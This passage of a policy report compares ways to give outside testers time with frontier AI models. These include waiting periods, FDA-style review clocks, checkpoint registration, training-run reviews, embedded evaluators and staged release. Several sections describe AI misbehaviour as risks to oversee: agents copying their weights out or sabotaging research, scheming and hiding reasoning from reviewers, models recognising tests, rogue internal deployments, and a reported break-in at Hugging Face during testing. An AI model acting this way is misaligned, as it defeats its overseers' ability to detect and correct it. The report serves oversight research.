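The order does not name CAISI, the government body that tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the other agencies must consult NIST's director. The order assigns the benchmark to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, although Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists NIST among the bodies that build it. Companies can still arrange separate tests with CAISI.

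The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting other officials. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Several agencies build the benchmark together, which weakens the objection a little, but they all belong to the same government and the director has the final say.

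Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who know cybersecurity, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. The government would keep the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. With a 30-day maximum, the centres would do best to check the benchmark before a model arrives, because checking it afterwards would leave less time for testing.

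### Waiting periods before internal use

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes. A minimum testing period that delayed only public release would not have affected what the company did with the model during those months.

AI Futures Notes argues that internal use may be more dangerous than public release. A company could let a model do much of the research for its successor. If the model had harmful aims, it could build a successor that shared them, and the successor might be capable enough to appear safe in every test before release. Testers would have needed to examine the earlier model before it did that research. The article also warns that delaying only the public release widens the gap between what a company can do and what everyone else knows about.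 It accepts that such a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and calls its overall conclusion tentative.

This argument is strongest once models can do AI research without people. Amodei said in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to soon.

#### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and may lengthen it. The company's wait applies after it trains each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

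The wait alone would not guarantee any testing, because a company could leave the model idle for 60 days and then start using it. The wait also would not stop the company from selling the model to customers during that time. Amodei's outline covers testing and auditing under a separate principle, so the protection would come from the wait and that principle together.

Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than any person. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 (Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The effect is small because researchers would keep using the best model that had already completed its wait, which would be only slightly less capable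 than the one still waiting. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would not provide that much time.

Their figures depend on one forecast of how AI research will speed up. Even if the figures are right, a wait that barely slows the field could still help testers. Sixty calendar days is more than twice as long as 20 business days, and is enough time to design new tests as well as run existing ones. Fourteen days would mostly allow the quick tests that Charnock and colleagues listed for short windows.

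#### Registering each checkpoint with an auditor

Under annawang's proposal, a developer would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and file it with an auditor. For the next 10 days, the developer could use that version of the model only for safety testing. The auditor could later compare fingerprints to confirm that the version in use is the one that went through the waiting period, without receiving the weights.

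The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a set level of ability would be exempt, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The minimum could rise to 90 days because some problems take longer to appear, such as those in models that work for long periods, remember earlier tasks or operate in large groups.

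The developer could continue training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered also blocking training of the next checkpoint, but rejected this because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission halted their training. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause, so the next model might improve much more than usual.

annawang also allows for emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early to respond to that incident. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

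Other proposals would instead restrict which AI systems can be used for research. The AI Futures Project has suggested that only systems trained at least nine months earlier should carry out or assist AI research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. That would end any secret lead and let the public see what models a company was working with. But it would also give companies a new reason to release models quickly, since they could not use them in their own research until then. Without a separate testing requirement, Brinton's rule could shorten the time available for testing.

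### Review clocks for drugs and medical devices

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has for decades set time limits for the FDA's reviews of drugs and medical devices.

| What the company wants to do | Time limit in the law | If the FDA has not answered in time |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new drug on people | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Sell a new drug | 180 days, or longer by agreement | The company keeps waiting |
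| Sell a device similar to one already on the market | 90 days | The company keeps waiting |
| Sell a new type of device with low or moderate risk | 120 days | The company keeps waiting |
| Sell a high-risk device | 180 days | The company keeps waiting |

In practice, the FDA works to targets for review times that it negotiates with the industry, which pays fees that help fund the reviews. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is ten months, or six for a priority review. Both periods start after a 60-day check of the application, so the company can expect an answer about twelve months after applying, or eight for a priority review.

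These time limits mostly apply to the regulator's review and do not determine how long the company must test. A drug company usually spends years on human trials before it applies for approval, and the FDA then spends months examining the results. A tester who gets 20 days with an AI model has to produce much of the evidence as well as judge it. Comparing 20 days with 180 therefore understates the difference in scrutiny.

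For AI, the FDA's rules about what happens when a review is unfinished are more useful than its figures. If the FDA misses a deadline for approving a product, the company still cannot sell the product. The delay costs the company money, which gives it good reason to supply complete information and pay for enough reviewers. A drug trial, by contrast, may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so the FDA has to find any serious problem quickly. Executive Order 14409 resembles the rule for trials, except that the government cannot use the order to stop a release if it objects.

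The FDA can also refuse an incomplete drug application during the first 60 days, and it pauses a device review while it waits for the company to answer important questions. An AI law could copy both rules by starting the testing period only when testers have working access and the documents they need, and pausing it if the developer's connection fails. Otherwise the developer's own delays could use up the testing period.

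### When the model changes on day 12

Suppose a law requires 20 calendar days of testing before release. The testers receive checkpoint A on day 0 and find a way around its safeguards. On day 12 the developer delivers checkpoint B, which fixes the weakness. The law could treat B in several ways.

| Rule | Earliest release of B | Days of testing for B |
|---|---|---|
| The clock keeps running | Day 20 | 8 |
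| A changed checkpoint adds 7 days | Day 27 | 15 |
| The clock restarts | Day 32 | 20 |

Eight days is very little time for testing. In the earlier four-week example, a team needed 7.5 days just to complete its 900 runs. If it repeated them all on B, it would have half a day left to read 300 hours' worth of transcripts. Quick trials would also provide weaker evidence. If the team ran 200,000 a day and saw no failures, eight days of trials would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.9 in a million, compared with 0.75 in a million after 20 days.

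A developer could also exploit a testing period that doesn't restart when the model changes. It could submit a half-finished model and replace it on day 19 with the one it intended to sell. This would count as 20 days of testing under the law, but the testers would have had the final model for only one day.

Restarting the testing period after each change prevents this but discourages developers from fixing problems. A developer that found a weakness on day 19 could release the model the next day with the weakness still in it, or fix it and wait until day 39. Some would choose the earlier date, especially if they thought nobody else would find the problem.

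If a company submits a major amendment while the FDA is reviewing a drug, the agency can move its target date back by three months without restarting the review. The 7-day extension in the table follows the same idea. It gives testers time to check the repair and what it may have broken, without discarding all their work on A.

A law could also let the testing period continue, rather than restart, if B was similar enough to A. That would suit a small correction, but it would require measuring the similarity, and in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum judged the available techniques not yet reliable.

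Under annawang's proposal, each checkpoint has its own waiting period. If that period were 20 days and the rule covered release as well as internal use, the developer could release A on day 20 and replace it with B on day 32. Customers would have a model with a known weakness for 12 days, unless the developer blocked the attack with a separate filter. Overlapping waiting periods would also divide the testers' attention. If a developer filed a checkpoint every four days, five would be waiting at any time. Each would complete its 20 days, but the same team would have to test all five.

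### Objections to a fixed period

#### Competitors will not wait

Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 60 days while its competitors did not could lose much of its lead. The Straits Times interprets the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommended as a sign of this pressure.

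A law would solve the competitive problem among American companies, because all of them would have to wait, but it would not bind companies abroad. Amodei therefore combines the proposal with controls on chip exports and an attempt to coordinate with China. A rule's cost to a company also depends on what it blocks. A ban on using a new model for research would still let the company earn money from customers, while a delay to the release would not. The competitive objection therefore applies more strongly to acting alone, or to blocking sales, than to common rules in general.

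#### The public gets useful models later

Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could also delay access to new abilities for companies that build products on frontier models. According to AI Futures Notes, a public release gives a wide range of defenders the chance to prepare for misuse and helps society learn what the models can do.

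The executive order gives trusted partners early access so that a power company, for example, could search its own software for flaws before criminals had the same tool. According to AI Futures Notes, such a limited release would probably miss most of the benefits of a public one. Small organisations with weak defences are unlikely to be among the partners.

The harm from delay depends on the type of danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, so a long wait may hurt them. In biology, according to AI Futures Notes, attackers probably have more of an advantage, and companies can more easily make models refuse dangerous requests without hindering defenders. The case for waiting is therefore stronger in biology, which the order's benchmark does not cover.

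#### The numbers are arbitrary

Nobody has shown why the minimum should be 20 days rather than 19. The American review period fell from 90 days to 30 after political pressure, and proposed waits for internal use range from ten days to nine months. Tests also vary widely in how long they take. The trial that measured whether AI helped beginners in a biology laboratory ran for 58 days, too long for 20 business days or the order's 30 days. A 60-day wait would have left two days for analysis.

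A fixed number is still easy to check. An auditor can count days, but must judge whether a company tested "enough". The FDA's 90 and 180 days are round numbers too, and the agency can pause or extend its reviews when a case needs more time. An AI rule could likewise set a shortest wait for any covered model and allow a longer period for slow tests. Lawmakers would have to revise the minimum as models take on longer tasks. annawang's range of 10 to 90 days allows for that, although someone would have to decide when to raise the minimum.

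#### Companies will wait without learning anything

A company could satisfy a 20-day minimum testing period by giving two testers a slow connection and a version of the model that refuses most of their requests. It could also repeat old tests that the model is sure to pass. The testing period might then make the release look safer than it was.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to the minimum testing period, such as a required level of access for testers, a list of questions the tests must address, and a published statement from the testers on whether they had enough time. They could also require the company to delay release until it has answered any serious finding. Each condition makes the rule harder to evade but gives the company and the assessor more to dispute.

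Companies can use extra time well. Anthropic says a six-week delay to its next model helped it move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count does not show how serious the issues were, and Anthropic chose both the delay and the work. A company that waited only because the law required it might do much less in the same time.

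## Assessment that does not wait for the release date

A laboratory can test a toy shortly before it goes on sale, because the toy cannot choke a child while it is still in the factory's warehouse. An AI model, however, can do harm while it is still inside the company. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* starts from this difference and describes three dangers that testing just before release largely misses.

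- Theft. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards. The risk begins once the company has trained a capable model, and it lasts as long as the company stores the weights.
- Misuse by employees. A few people inside the company could secretly use a very capable model for their own ends.
- Loss of control. An AI agent with aims that its developer did not intend might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. It could do this during training or internal use.

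METR recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous abilities before most employees start using it. It also recommended better security, monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and published policies on how the company decides to train larger models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their safety. Axios cites the incident as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that release to customers is no longer the important barrier to harm. The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before any release decision, though one case does not show how common such behaviour is.

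A late test also comes when the company has the most to lose from a bad result. By then the company has paid for the training, and competitors may be about to launch. If testers find a fault halfway through training instead, the company can change the training data without missing a launch date.

Companies' own rules still focus on release. OpenAI applies the risk process in its governance framework to models it has released. The process covers models used internally in only some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

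### Tests at intervals during training

The simplest alternative is to test several checkpoints during training. The developer supplies each checkpoint, and the testers run much the same tests on each one and report how the scores change. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-5 by giving outside testers early checkpoints to examine for deception, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to plan laboratory work.

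Testers can assess models on a fixed schedule or when a trigger occurs. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, whether in training or after release. Its other triggers are major changes to a released system, such as adding web search or a fine-tuning service, and outside research that lets users draw more capability from an existing model.

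In the earlier four-week example, the testers spent the first week on preparation. If they had tested a checkpoint a month before, they could have skipped most of that week and would have found the broken tool before it spoiled a third of their runs.

This method fails if the model changes a lot after the last test. Developers often add skills and safeguards late, so a low score on an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the final one. A trigger can also fail if the benchmark is too easy, because testers see no jump when an old model and a much better new one both score about 95%. Testing earlier also does not make the test itself safe. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests and tighter containment help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

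### Reviews of the training run

Testing a checkpoint shows how the model behaves at one moment. A reviewer of the training run also asks how it came to behave that way. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes such reviews for post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's skills and behavior.

Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A finished model could hide this from testers if it misbehaved only where people could not see and its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might be clumsier and write down a plan to behave well until training ends. Later training might then remove the written plan without removing the aim.

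Apollo divides the reviews into three kinds.

| Review | What the developer supplies | What a reviewer could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Intermediate checkpoints and their written reasoning | Whether a bad tendency appeared and then disappeared from view | The model may behave differently in its actual training |
| Data inspections | Example answers, practice tasks, scoring rules and the model's recorded attempts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and which data caused it | The developer has to expose valuable secrets |
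| Process reviews | A log of the problems staff noticed and the changes they made | Whether staff repeatedly trained away the warning signs | Nobody knows how much of this is too much |

Suppose staff notice that a model writes in its reasoning about cheating on practice tasks, so they train it on examples of more honest reasoning. The cheating comes back in a new form, and they repeat the training. After ten rounds the reasoning looks clean. The model may have stopped cheating or may have learned not to write about it. Each correction was sensible, but together they trained the model to look honest to the people reading its reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the final model would not know there had been ten rounds.

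Protecting trade secrets is the largest practical obstacle. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. A clever training method is harder to protect because it may take only two sentences to explain, and a reviewer who understands it will remember it. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. A reviewer could also send questions for an automated grader to apply to the data and receive only the scores, although writing good questions almost certainly requires seeing some of the data.

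Apollo expects no delay to releases, because reviewers can work while training continues. It also says developers' own alignment teams are already rushed and have little commercial reason to search for a fault that customers cannot see.

There is little evidence for the method. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, though it thinks this is likely. Nobody has yet found a real scheming model to test the reviews on. Apollo also plans to conduct the reviews itself, so it has an interest in demand for them. Developers could start with the first kind of review, which would take little effort, by running an outside team's tests on their own checkpoints and returning the results.

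### Periodic risk reports on a whole company

In a third approach, an assessor examines all of a company's most capable models at set intervals, rather than a single model. The assessor also examines how employees use the models and how well the company monitors them, and then publishes a judgement about the risk.

METR assessed four companies at once, without waiting for a release, in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human knowing. It did not say that this had happened. Nobody could have reached this conclusion from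 a finished model alone, because it depends partly on whether the company would notice such a deployment.

Developers also write risk reports about themselves, which outsiders can check. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating its own research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

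Anthropic reported again in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Periodic reports suit things that change slowly, such as a company's security and incident handling, but their main weakness is that a model can be released and come into wide use between two reports. An assessor could report more often, but each report would then have to rest on less work.

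### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer over a long period, with access close to an employee's. The evaluator does not have to wait for the developer to hand over a model, and can notice problems that nobody thought to report. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three limits of such tests: some of the worst harms may come from internal use; much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs; and models increasingly recognise tests. Embedding evaluators clearly helps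 with the first two. It helps with the third only if the evaluators can read records of ordinary internal use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

#### The pledges of September 2026

That month, the leaders of several frontier companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic promised outsiders employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on 12 September.

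More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for embedded evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees. They also wanted several evaluation organisations in each company, a direct line to the board, protection from lawsuits over unflattering findings, and redactions only for narrow reasons and for a limited time. The signatories said embedding should complement other outside oversight, not replace it.

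OpenAI published its own terms four days later. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they list four areas and seven principles for assessors, and give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Such a delay keeps attackers from learning of a weakness before it is fixed, but without a set limit it could also keep the public uninformed.

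#### What deep access produced at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its findings, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. A Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto a report but can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models, and that METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

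On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, based on a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other non-public data that the company provided. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR described Anthropic using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. A tester with only a finished model could not have learned this, because it depends on how the company's own researchers work.

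Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. That is a serious reason, since a safety report that helped every company move faster would defeat its own purpose. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

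The loss matters more than usual here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have read it differently. Without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement, although it no longer has to trust Anthropic's alone.

NPR reports that the assessment still raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and that some people called for new regulation.

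#### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's plans, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

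| Assessor | What it is to examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with no payment |
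| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six people working for four months have roughly 500 person-days, compared with 100 for the team in the four-week example. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly how limits on its access affected its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

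Other terms are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which a test at release would miss, but it can send its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

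Critics made the same point about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been its technical contact for outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". He and two colleagues say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

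OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, but judged that the arrangements fell short of Altman's commitment.

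#### The dispute of December 2026

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. He was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

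Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo accepted those terms as a first step, so its complaint is about a further reduction from them.

OpenAI's announcement partly supports Apollo's account. The company had promised material on selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, for the first stage alone. Apollo was also supposed to judge whether models had tried to subvert controls during internal use, which nobody could do from part of one training run. But the assessment has two stages, and Chen referred to initial access, so more could follow later. The talks were still going on, so neither account is final.

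Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models and that outside assessors are the better option. This approach requires considerable trust in a company that also decides how much those assessors see.

### Release in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a limited group of users first and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. These users try the model on real tasks, which shows the developer failures that its testers did not imagine. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to the system card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. In a statement that ConductAtlas also quotes, OpenAI describes a wider strategy of releasing models in small steps, which it says lets it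 learn from real use before more powerful ones arrive.

Partners can produce far more trials than a test team. If 200 partners each used a model 10,000 times a day for two weeks, they would run 28 million trials. A failure that occurs once in ten million trials would have a 94% chance of appearing at least once. In the 4 million trials that the earlier team ran in 20 days, the chance was 33%.

That advantage applies to accidents but much less to attacks. Companies that a developer has chosen as partners have little reason to ask for help with a weapon, so their records provide almost no evidence about people who would. Partners may also miss a subtle fault or not report it. A staged release also starts after the internal use that worried METR.

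### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

After a full release, the developer can scan requests and answers for signs of misuse, collect reports from users, and correct or withdraw the model. A failure that occurs once in ten million uses would occur about ten times a day in a model used 100 million times a day. A monitor that recognised half of them would probably find several on the first day, which no test team could match.

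That information comes from cases that have already harmed the public. That is tolerable for wrong tax calculations but not for instructions for a biological weapon. Some victims, such as applicants whom a faulty hiring tool rejects, also never find out that they have anything to report.

Withdrawal works only where the developer keeps control of the model. If customers reach the model through the developer's own interface, the developer can shut off access within hours, though this disrupts every product built on it. Reporting rules, such as the 72-hour limit in the proposed FRONTIER Act, add a duty to tell someone about a problem, but reporting the problem does not fix it.

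### Which methods save time

Some of these methods give assessors more time before people are exposed to a model, while others have them continue the assessment after exposure has begun.

| Method | Effect on the time limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at intervals | Eases it | Testers prepare before the final version exists |
| Training-run reviews | Ease it | Reviewers work while training continues |
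| Company-wide reports | Ease it for procedures, but not for a new model | The schedule does not depend on a launch, but a model can come out between reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Ease it if the access is continuous | The team need not start again with each model |
| Staged release | Mostly moves it | Testing continues while some customers use the model |
| Monitoring after release | Moves it | The developer learns of a failure once it has happened |

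Embedded evaluators can do more with longer contracts. Transluce's six weeks are longer than most testing windows on record, but they are still a limited period and include the end-of-year holidays. A team that stayed for years could follow one model from its first checkpoint to its retirement, and could start a slow experiment, such as the eight-week biology trial, well before anyone set a launch date.

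None of the methods reduces the total work. Someone still has to read the transcripts, and reviewing a training run adds much more to read. Companies that release several models a year could keep an embedded team as busy as the testers it replaced.

### The case for keeping a check before release

METR thought tests before release were probably necessary for responsible development, since they can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or for spreading knowledge of weapons. But it objected to treating an unreleased model as safe.

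Assessment before release matters most for models with open weights, which anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model, see how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Monitoring and staged release depend on the developer's control, so neither can correct a mistake after that point, and any harm has to be prevented before the weights go online.

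A release check can also give the assessor bargaining power, like the FDA's power over drug companies that cannot sell without its approval. Apollo had no such power in December because OpenAI did not need its approval, though Apollo could complain in public and describe its limits in its reports. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors a stronger right to information but would still let a company release a model without waiting for them.

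The drawback of this power is that a company with a finished product will press the assessor to hurry. Combining assessment during training with a check at the end could reduce that pressure. If an outside team had followed the model through training, the final check could be short, and would mainly confirm that the version on sale was the one the team had examined and that its safeguards worked. But if the developer had changed the model in the last week, the team would first have to find out how much of its earlier work still applied.
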